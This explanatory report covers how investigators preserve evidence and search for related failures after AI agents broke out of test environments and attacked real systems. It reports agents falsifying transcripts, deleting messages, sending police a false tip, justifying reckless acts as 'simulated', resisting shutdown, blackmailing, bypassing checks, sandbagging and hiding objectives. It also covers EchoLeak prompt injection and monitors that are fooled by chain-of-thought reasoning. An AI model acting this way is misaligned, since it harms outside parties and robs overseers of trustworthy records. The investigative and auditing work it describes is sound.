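Much of the evidence about an AI system disappears within hours or weeks unless someone saves it. METR could ask for a fuller set of transcripts because OpenAI still had them, but it could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Investigators also have to check the evidence that survives, because some of it comes from the system under suspicion.

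### What investigators need

An investigator needs several kinds of evidence to reconstruct one failure and look for others like it, and each kind can be lost in a different way.

| Evidence | What it is for | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Running the same model again | The developer updates or retires it, sometimes without changing its name |
| Harness and system instructions (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Recreating the conditions in which the agent worked | Engineers edit them and keep only the latest copy |
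| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words | Repeating a run as closely as possible | Nobody records them for each run |
| Retrieved documents | Seeing what the model had read | Their owners change or delete them |
| Tool outputs | Seeing what the agent's commands returned | The harness shortens or discards them |
| Transcripts | Following the agent's actions and stated reasons | The developer deletes them on a schedule, or a machine resets |
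| Network logs | Checking which outside systems the agent contacted | Nobody switched logging on, or new entries overwrite old ones |
| Training data and reward records (the scores the model received in training) | Tracing where a behaviour came from | The developer discards them or refuses to share them |

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which means that they collect first what will vanish first. They start with the computer's working memory and move on to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems:

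1. the memory of the AI chips, which holds unfinished calculations;
2. the context window, meaning the full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents;
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the memory of the computers that run the harness;
5. logs of requests and responses;
6. the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches;
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and any notes it keeps between tasks;
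8. the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its checkpoints;
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

An investigator who arrives a week later has probably lost the first four items on the list unless the system was already recording them, so the list is most useful to developers, who can decide what to record before anything fails. The order is only a default. For example, if a company deletes its logs after 30 days but edits its retrieval store every hour, the investigator should copy the store first.

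Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the longest-lasting evidence in this list, such as weights and training data, is often the best for explaining a failure, but usually only the developer has it. The people who first notice the harm can seldom get access to it.

### Three levels of access

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, training data and development records. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including its logs, instructions, retrieval store and tool records. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour.

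Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate these levels with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, the firm and a regulator all investigate.

The provider has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned examples, which somebody planted in the fine-tuning data to change the model's behaviour. It can then look for related failures in every version it trained on those examples, including versions that other customers use. But if only the firm has the client records, the provider can't tell who received bad advice.

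The firm has grey-box access and finds that a suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its transaction checks ran as configured. It can search its logs for other clients whom the assistant steered before anyone noticed. It should also review how it configured the checks, because they let one unauthorised transaction through and may have let others through. It can't see whether the same model misled another firm's clients.

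The regulator starts with black-box access and has only the reported outputs and the name of the version. It later learns that the provider has updated the model, so a test that found no failures in the new version would be weak evidence about the old one. The regulator can use a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it can't establish whether the fault lay in the model or in the material the firm gave it. A regulator could also collect complaints from many firms and notice a pattern that no single firm would see, but it could not show that the failures shared a cause.

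In the example, the provider's finding gets high confidence, the firm's medium and the regulator's low. Real cases are less clear-cut. Even with white-box access to its own models, Anthropic found no single root cause for their biased reasoning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and do not automatically prove a cause. Their procedure has not been tested across real investigations.

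### Three kinds of cause

An investigator also has to decide which evidence bears on which explanation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

- system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, system instructions and harness;
- contextual factors, which come from the particular task, tools and information;
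- cognitive errors, which are observable mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted.

The term "cognitive error" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. One failure can involve all three kinds of cause. In Anthropic's incidents, the open internet connection was a contextual factor, the biased reasoning was a cognitive error, and whatever in training produced that reasoning was a system factor. To find related failures, an investigator would check other environments for the open connection, search other transcripts for the same reasoning, and test other models with the same training.

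Ezell and colleagues also group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Documentation and records of changes mainly reveal system factors, while information about tools mainly reveals contextual ones. To identify a cognitive error, an investigator needs the agent's recorded reasoning and actions, or must rerun the agent.

EchoLeak was a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft repaired the weakness after researchers reported it. According to Ezell and colleagues, public advisories left out the information needed to establish why the assistant complied. It may have failed to recognise the hidden text as an attack, or recognised it and complied anyway. In the second case, a filter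 for hidden text would not stop it from obeying a malicious request that arrived openly. Outsiders can't judge whether the repair was adequate without the logs, the assistant's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

### Why a transcript is testimony

A transcript, unlike a paper ballot, comes from the system under investigation, so investigators should treat it as testimony, which is often true but must be checked against other evidence.

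The model writes the chain of thought in a transcript and any summary of its own work, but the harness normally records the commands and their outputs, which makes those records harder to fake. An agent that gains enough control over its machine can still tamper with them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified.

Transcripts can also be incomplete without any deception. Most of the transcripts METR received seemed to be missing a small amount of activity, partly because resets of the agents' machines had wiped recent entries. An investigator should rule out such ordinary causes before treating a gap as concealment.

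The remedy is to compare transcripts with records that the agent could not write to. Hugging Face had such a record of the July attack. It logged more than 17,000 events, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. An investigator with both sets of records could pick events from Hugging Face's log and look for the agents responsible, then pick attacks from the transcripts and look for them in the log.

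This comparison depends on accurate times. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and the company told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them itself and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Developers could avoid this work by recording the time of each action as it happens.

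Any disagreement between the records is a finding, even if nobody can explain it yet. If an attack appears in the outside log but not in the transcripts, some transcripts may be missing or false, or another model may have taken part. If it appears only in a transcript, it may have failed before it reached the target, or the outside log may be incomplete. Investigators should publish the mismatches they can't resolve, because any of them could help uncover a failure that nobody had noticed.

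A record stored on a separate system is not independent if the agent can reach that system. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the service behind it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and found no case where they succeeded. METR thought the agents had probably not altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. A digital fingerprint of the copy, like those Halderman published for Antrim's files, would reveal changes made after 20 July but not earlier ones.

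### How far to trust a chain of thought

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions for models to avoid two common failings: giving reasons other than the real ones and omitting something that affected the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the written reasoning is incomplete. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that models' explicit reasoning is not always faithful.

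Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the position in its title that the real reasoning is hidden inside the model. In a 2025 METR post cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. Both views could be partly right. A hint can influence a short answer without leaving any trace in the text, but an agent planning an attack over several days probably has to write down much of the plan.

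Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they cheated. But when developers strongly penalised such reasoning, models could learn to hide the cheating. An investigator therefore needs the reward records to find out whether a developer trained a model in this way. If so, a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence that the model did not cheat.

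Newer methods look inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that existing checks can detect unfaithful reasoning but explain little about how it develops. Their system, VERITAS, translates the model's internal calculations into words as the model writes each part of its reasoning. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to detect from these translations where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. An investigator would need access to the model's internals to use this method, so it would not work on a model the developer had deleted.

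For now, if an agent admits in its chain of thought to breaking the rules, an investigator can treat the admission as a strong lead and check it against what the agent did. The investigator should not clear an agent because its chain of thought contains no admission.

### Repairing a system without losing the evidence

After a failure, the developer has good reason to change or withdraw the system quickly. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, and encrypting a model doesn't necessarily destroy it. But it meant that METR's investigators couldn't access the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

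Investigators must still be able to run a withdrawn version after the public loses access to it. Before making repairs, a developer should copy the model, harness, settings and retrieval store together, because a saved model may behave differently with new instructions or documents. Investigators could then run the copy in a sealed environment. They could also give the old and repaired versions the same tests, to check that the repair worked and caused no new problems. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists responses to incidents among the points where things can go wrong with an AI system.

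Outsiders also need to know which version they are testing. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), Anthropic's version names refer to fixed models, whereas OpenAI can change the model behind names such as Sol. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December Google will send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. An investigator who repeated an old test under the old name might see no failure because a different model had answered.

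Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation to prevent this. A provider would supply a verifiable, dated record linking each observed output to the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not define this kind of attestation.

### What developers promise to keep

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers.

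The promise is valuable, but it does not mention harnesses, training checkpoints or transcripts of the models' ordinary work, which an investigator also needs. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which the promise would cover only if the company had used it significantly. Keeping weights also does not give outsiders access to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic normally withdraws retired models from public use. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3 but has not promised the same for later models.

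Cost is one reason for withdrawing old models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to how many there are. These are weaker objections to storing a model and running it only when an investigator needs it, and Anthropic calls preserving the weights low-cost.

Security is a more serious objection. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a developer discovering after release that a model is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help someone build biological weapons. If the developer keeps the weights, somebody could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to preserve model weights. A reader of his post suggests keeping such a model offline in a maximum-security facility, possibly with a date for permanent deletion. This is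 a reasonable compromise, since investigators may learn the most from a model that turned out to be dangerous, but the developer should not be able to delete it before they have finished.

Keeping transcripts raises a privacy objection because they can contain people's messages and account details. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Legal uncertainty can also discourage companies from keeping records, since they may worry about being liable for the contents.

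Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if investigators need them. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or handle financial decisions. Public reports could contain edited logs, while investigators could ask for the full versions. This would protect most users' privacy. However, an extension comes too late for failures that nobody notices during the initial period.

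Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete records of a developer's own tests, which need not contain customer data. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company did not report it until September. If it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone long before anyone searched for it.

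## Searching existing records for missed incidents

Even if a developer has kept its transcripts, a later search can miss failures because investigators leave out the relevant records or don't recognise the failures in the records they include.

### The July search

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline. That day it found transcripts in which a model might have got online, so it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April.

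According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had until then monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a random 10% sample would have had about a 50% chance of missing all six runs.

The July search had a different weakness. It relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and it missed a set of transcripts in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, scanned it, and found the fourth incident, from January. Assembling records for METR had therefore helped to uncover a failure before METR's investigation began.

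| Model | What led it outside the test | What it did to real systems | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on its simulated target, and a real company had nearly the same name | Downloaded user data and altered records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read instructions naming a software package that nobody had registered | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | July |
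| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another company's system, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script | July |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information | August |

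### The wider search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and transcripts from training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included the logs of subagents, to which an agent hands parts of its task. One run can produce several subagent logs, so the total cannot be compared directly with the 141,006 runs in July.

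Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about one in 52. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

In August Anthropic also ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests. It found no run in which a model had broken out of the company's isolated environments to reach outside systems, but it did find several incorrect settings that models had used without compromising anything outside. These are related failures, since a mistake in setting up the environment had again given a model access it should not have had.

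### How a two-stage search works

Investigators can use the same general method on any archive that is too large to read:

1. Define the population, meaning every record that could contain a related failure.
2. Run a cheap filter over all of it, set to flag too much rather than too little.
3. Review each flagged record closely.
4. Have people confirm the apparent failures.
5. Check that the search finds failures the investigators already know about.

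The filter should flag generously, because flagging a harmless transcript only adds one more file to review, while a real failure that the filter misses won't reach any later stage of review. Web addresses appear in a lot of harmless text, including computer code and documentation, which helps explain why Anthropic had 9.2 million transcripts left to review.

Even a broad filter can miss incidents. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an internal service, and the transcript of an agent that posted only there might contain no public address. A filter can also miss an address if the harness shortened a command's output before saving it.

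Losses at each stage compound. Suppose the population includes 90% of the related failures, the filter flags 95% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the ones it sees. The recall of the whole search is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%. A perfect reviewer would raise it only to about 86%, because the other failures never reach the reviewer.

Having people check the findings removes false ones and corrects details. On 10 September Anthropic corrected its statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, because the model had tried several but entered only one. Reviewers can also dismiss real failures. Anthropic admits that when automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second person should therefore check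 a sample of the dismissed cases.

Finding the four known incidents again was a necessary but easy test of the wider search, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the filter. They were also similar to each other. All four came from the same partner's cybersecurity tests, and in all four the model had reached the public internet. A harder test would include planted transcripts of other failures, such as an attack on an internal service or a run in which the agent's reasoning sounds responsible.

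### Missing records and unrecognised failures

The July search missed the January incident because the transcripts it covered did not include that incident, so a better reviewer would not have found it either. To check for this kind of gap, an investigator needs a list of runs from another source, such as the developer's records of computing use, to compare with the transcripts by month, model and environment. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025, so a complete list would have to start then.

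Some relevant records may belong to another organisation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. A search of Anthropic's own tests for accidental internet access would have missed this incident, because AISI ran the test and had given the model internet access on purpose.

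In October the company disclosed more failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

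ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, describes incidents found in the review that began in July. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the four break-ins. It found them after extending the review to tests that used real websites, its staff's own use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. In one case, a university's online analysis tool returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview, which then found a flaw in the site and ran its calculations on the university's server.

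In another incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police only in October, and they called the delay unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, which was after the company had published the result of its wider search.

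These cases don't contradict that result, because Anthropic had claimed only that there was nothing else as severe. If their transcripts were among the 481 million, the reviewing model either overlooked them or rated them below that level. Otherwise, the set of transcripts searched was still too narrow. The police tip would have been easy to overlook, because the model's instructions forbade destructive submissions but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, and a completed web form doesn't look like a break-in. Police systems treated the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective and nobody there had a reason to contact Anthropic.

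A severity threshold is useful for deciding what to announce first, but investigators should still record the failures below it.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed mistakes in running the tests, which had misled the models about where they were. It was encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real company. By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and it published the evidence for both on 9 September.

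Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the command results from that model's transcript, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so the misleading instructions don't fully explain its mistake.

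Anthropic also reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan in every rerun only when the text stated outright that its target was a live computer on the public internet.

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as authorized. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company's site from about 69% to 23%. The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, recurred within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its surroundings as simulated, so an investigator who searched for that claim would have found the Mythos 5 run but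 missed the Opus 4.6 run.

The operational diagnosis was incomplete rather than wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. Under that diagnosis, related failures would involve other open connections. But biased reasoning and recklessness could cause failures in any task, including one where internet access was absent or intended.

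Anthropic used AI classifiers to search its training records for cases in which a model had done something reckless or dishonest and justified it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved using websites and applications. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and, in one case, paid with a colleague's credit card. The websites were simulated, so nobody was harmed, and a search for real victims would have missed these cases. Anthropic is unsure how closely the milder biased reasoning it found in training is related to the reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident.

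However, the wider search still filtered records by internet access. That filter works if the problem is an open connection, but it would exclude a reckless act in a sealed environment before any reviewer could read the record. When a diagnosis changes, investigators should therefore reconsider which incidents the filter would miss.

The fourth incident revealed another fault in the harness. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a wrong setting stopped the command for quitting from working. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit, and it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, which is good evidence that having a way out matters. An investigator could list every test with the broken command and look for agents that had tried to stop and then carried on.

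### AI models as reviewers

The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which is too many for people to read. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than 380 years of full-time work. Five minutes would also be far too short for the runs in the four incidents, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours. AI models have to do most of the reading, so an investigator needs to know what those models tend to miss.

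Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on three of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcripts first, and a second filter checks what it flags. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted repeated statements in that model's chain of thought that the environment was simulated. This biased reasoning had also contributed to the failure itself. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, commands and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

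Removing the chain of thought does not always help. The monitor flagged the research model's run, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm in its chain of thought. The commands and results alone did not raise a flag. The safest approach is for the reviewer to read each transcript with and without the chain of thought, and to pass it on if either reading raises a flag.

A reviewer's instructions also affect what it flags. Anthropic's coding product has a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flagged all three transcripts almost immediately, probably because the opening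 instructions described an attack. They would work well for stopping a customer from hacking somebody, but they would be useless for this search because they would flag nearly every exercise.

Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models. This creates a conflict even if Claude doesn't tend to favour them, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes. For example, Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations, and a reviewer with the same training could have the same tendency.

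There is some evidence of this. Anthropic placed several of its models partway through the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts and asked whether the systems they were dealing with were real. Opus 4.8, the model behind the monitor, was among the least likely to say they were. The newer Mythos 5.1 said they were real about 65% of the time on one transcript and 79% on the other. This is only weak evidence about how well the models would review transcripts, because they were answering from inside them rather than reading them afterwards. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence well when they saw it piece by piece, so even the same model can be a useful reviewer if it doesn't see the original reasoning.

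These experiments compared Claude models only with one another, so they can't show whether another developer's model would have found more. An investigator could test this by giving models from two developers the same transcripts, including some planted failures, and having people read every case where the models disagree. A company that doesn't want to send its transcripts to a competitor could run an openly available model on its own computers. METR had a similar conflict at OpenAI, where it relied mainly on a model that had taken part in the attack.

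People still have to check the classifiers used to review records. Anthropic read through flagged outputs but could not verify every classifier's results by hand, and it acknowledges that some classifiers may have been badly designed. It has more confidence in comparisons, such as how often a model attacked with and without a warning, than in any single rate. This is sensible because a classifier that is always too lenient distorts both sides of a comparison in the same direction. That helps less in a search for missed incidents, where a lenient classifier finds fewer of them.

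### What METR was to add

Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, how to filter them and what counted as severe, and METR's independent investigation could test those choices. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the relevant models. The agreement it announced in September covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

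This is much broader than OpenAI's agreement, which ruled out looking for a wider pattern. METR could draw its own sample from the transcripts that Anthropic's filter discarded and have people or another developer's model read it. METR could also ask how Anthropic assembled the 481 million transcripts and what Anthropic left out.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by mid-November 2026, although eight weeks from the September announcement ended on 4 November. It has published two other assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's report alone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up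 its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

For the research assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what had been removed. If Anthropic has a similar right to remove evidence from the incident report, readers may learn whether METR trusts the search without seeing enough evidence to judge for themselves.

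## Testing the system for failures no record shows

A search of records can find only failures that left a trace. The fault behind the known failure may have caused others that nobody recorded, and it may cause more in situations that have not come up yet. To find those, an investigator has to run the system again, starting from the known fault and changing the conditions around it.

### Reproducing a fault and varying the conditions

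Suppose a shop that accepts returns for 30 days uses a language model to answer customers. A customer asks to return some headphones after 40 days and mentions having shopped there for eight years. The model replies that long-standing customers get 60 days, but the shop has no such rule.

The investigator replays the saved conversation up to the model's reply, using the same model version, instructions and settings. Because the model's answers vary, the investigator runs 200 replays and counts the replies that contain an invented rule. The investigator then changes one thing, runs another 200 and compares the counts. The results in this table are made up.

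| What the investigator changed | Replies with an invented rule, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The customer does not mention being loyal | 3 |
| The model has no instruction to leave every customer satisfied | 10 |
| The customer words the request differently | 21 |
| The item costs £2,000 instead of £40 | 22 |
| The customer writes in Spanish | 45 |
| The customer asks about an expired warranty instead of a refund | 27 |
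| The model has a tool for looking up the shop's rules | 2 |

With 24 failures in 200 replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, so the counts between 21 and 27 are no evidence of a difference. The customer's loyalty and the instruction to leave everyone satisfied both clearly matter, but neither is necessary for the failure, because the system still invents a few rules when either one is removed.

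The warranty result is the most useful for finding related failures. The model invents warranty rules about as often as refund rules, so a shop that corrected only its refund instructions would still have a model that invents warranty rules. The investigator can now search old conversations for warranty promises, which nobody had a reason to check before. The Spanish result is a reason to test other languages too.

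This method works only for failures that happen fairly often. If the model invented a rule once in several thousand replays, 200 runs would usually produce no invented rules under any condition, so the investigator could not tell which conditions mattered.

Removing one condition cleanly is also difficult. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, describes three common mistakes. The investigator may remove a condition only partly, for example by deleting the customer's remark about loyalty when the account record still shows eight years of orders. The change may have a side effect, for example if the deleted instruction also required the model to follow the shop's rules. Or two conditions may each be enough to cause the failure, so that removing either one alone changes nothing and the investigator wrongly dismisses both.

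### Finding out what a failure has in common with others

Researchers have used such changes to explain some alarming results. The post cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which models that faced deletion could blackmail people. One sentence in the instructions told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that sentence lowered Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The sentence accounts for most of the blackmail, but the remaining 18% is still substantial and unexplained.

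In another case, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models' instruction to finish some maths problems conflicted with their instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers stated which instruction took priority.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper by the same group as the post, turns this into a two-step method. The investigator reads the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses, then tests them by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, the researchers look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

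Researchers tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work, but errors already in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, it got around the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding work. If so, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised someone else to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

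The researchers then tested whether the model would hide its shortcut by choosing a narrow review that would miss it. They found no sign of this but put little weight on the result because the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

The explanation for the known failure determines where an investigator should look next. If the model misreads conflicting instructions, it may fail wherever instructions conflict, even on easy tasks. If it takes shortcuts to avoid work, long, tedious tasks are the better place to look, even when their instructions are clear.

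### Variant analysis

In software security, variant analysis means looking for flaws similar to a reported one, as Frank Borger did with the Therac-20. An engineer might look for the same pattern elsewhere in the code, examine the faulty component more closely, or work out why automated tests missed the flaw.

Google's Project Zero, which studies software flaws, has measured what happens when companies skip this work by tracking zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days that came to light in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used the year before. Variants made up 25% of zero-days in 2020, by Stone's count, and 17 of 41, or about 41%, in all of 2022, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than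 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

These figures are good evidence that a patch for a known flaw often leaves another exploitable flaw in place, but they are several years old and don't measure how likely any particular flaw is to have a variant. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, explains that attackers look for variants because they take the path of least resistance, so variants may be more common among exploited flaws than among flaws in general.

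In two cases, the company blocked the route that the reported attack had taken but left the underlying flaw in place, so attackers reached it by another route. In a third, Apple's programmers added a check that a number was not too large but forgot to check that it was not too small. Programmers fixed a flaw in Safari's browser engine in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016 when changing the code, and attackers were using it by 2022.

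The shop in the example would make the first mistake if it told its model never to offer 60-day refunds. The model could still offer 90-day refunds or invent a warranty. A later version might also bring the fault back, so the shop should keep the test conversations and repeat them after every update.

Variant analysis is easier in ordinary software because an engineer can search the code for a pattern. A model has no readable code to search for a fault like "invents rules for loyal customers", so the investigator has to search its behaviour. There are far too many possible conversations to try by hand.

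### Automated searches

Anthropic's tool Petri uses one AI model to test another. An investigator writes short instructions describing situations to explore, and Petri expands each one into a conversation with the model under test. It then scores the transcripts for how concerning and how bizarre they are, so that people can read the worst ones first. Bloom, a later tool, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many tests for it. After a known fault, Bloom is better suited to measuring how widely that fault appears, while Petri is better for finding faults nobody has described yet.

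Petri's results depend heavily on the starting instructions. The default set focuses on a fairly narrow range of situations, many of which give the tested system a chance to commit serious sabotage. Someone investigating the refund fault would learn little from these instructions and should write new ones about customers, prices and promises.

Transluce, a research organisation, has taken a more targeted approach. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train investigator agents to find prompts that produce a specified harmful behaviour. In a 2026 study, Chowdhury and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps and varies the prompts that work best. The search found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had no way to run any, but none that made it lash out at users in anger.

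A search like this can find a failure that ordinary testing would miss, but it gives little evidence of how often the failure happens, since few users would type the prompts it finds. The investigator should test the model on ordinary requests before calling such a failure common.

### Audits of models with a hidden fault

To measure how much a search misses, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to do whatever the automated scoring system used in training would score highly, even where its scores were mistaken. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it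 prompts and read its answers.

The three teams with full access found the objective, and the fourth team, without it, did not. This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence because that team may have been unlucky. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds a second case. In an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, seeing only the models' answers was not enough to identify which models deliberately performed below their ability.

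Human teams are expensive, and each team can do a given test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Its 56 test models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of then training the model not to admit to it.

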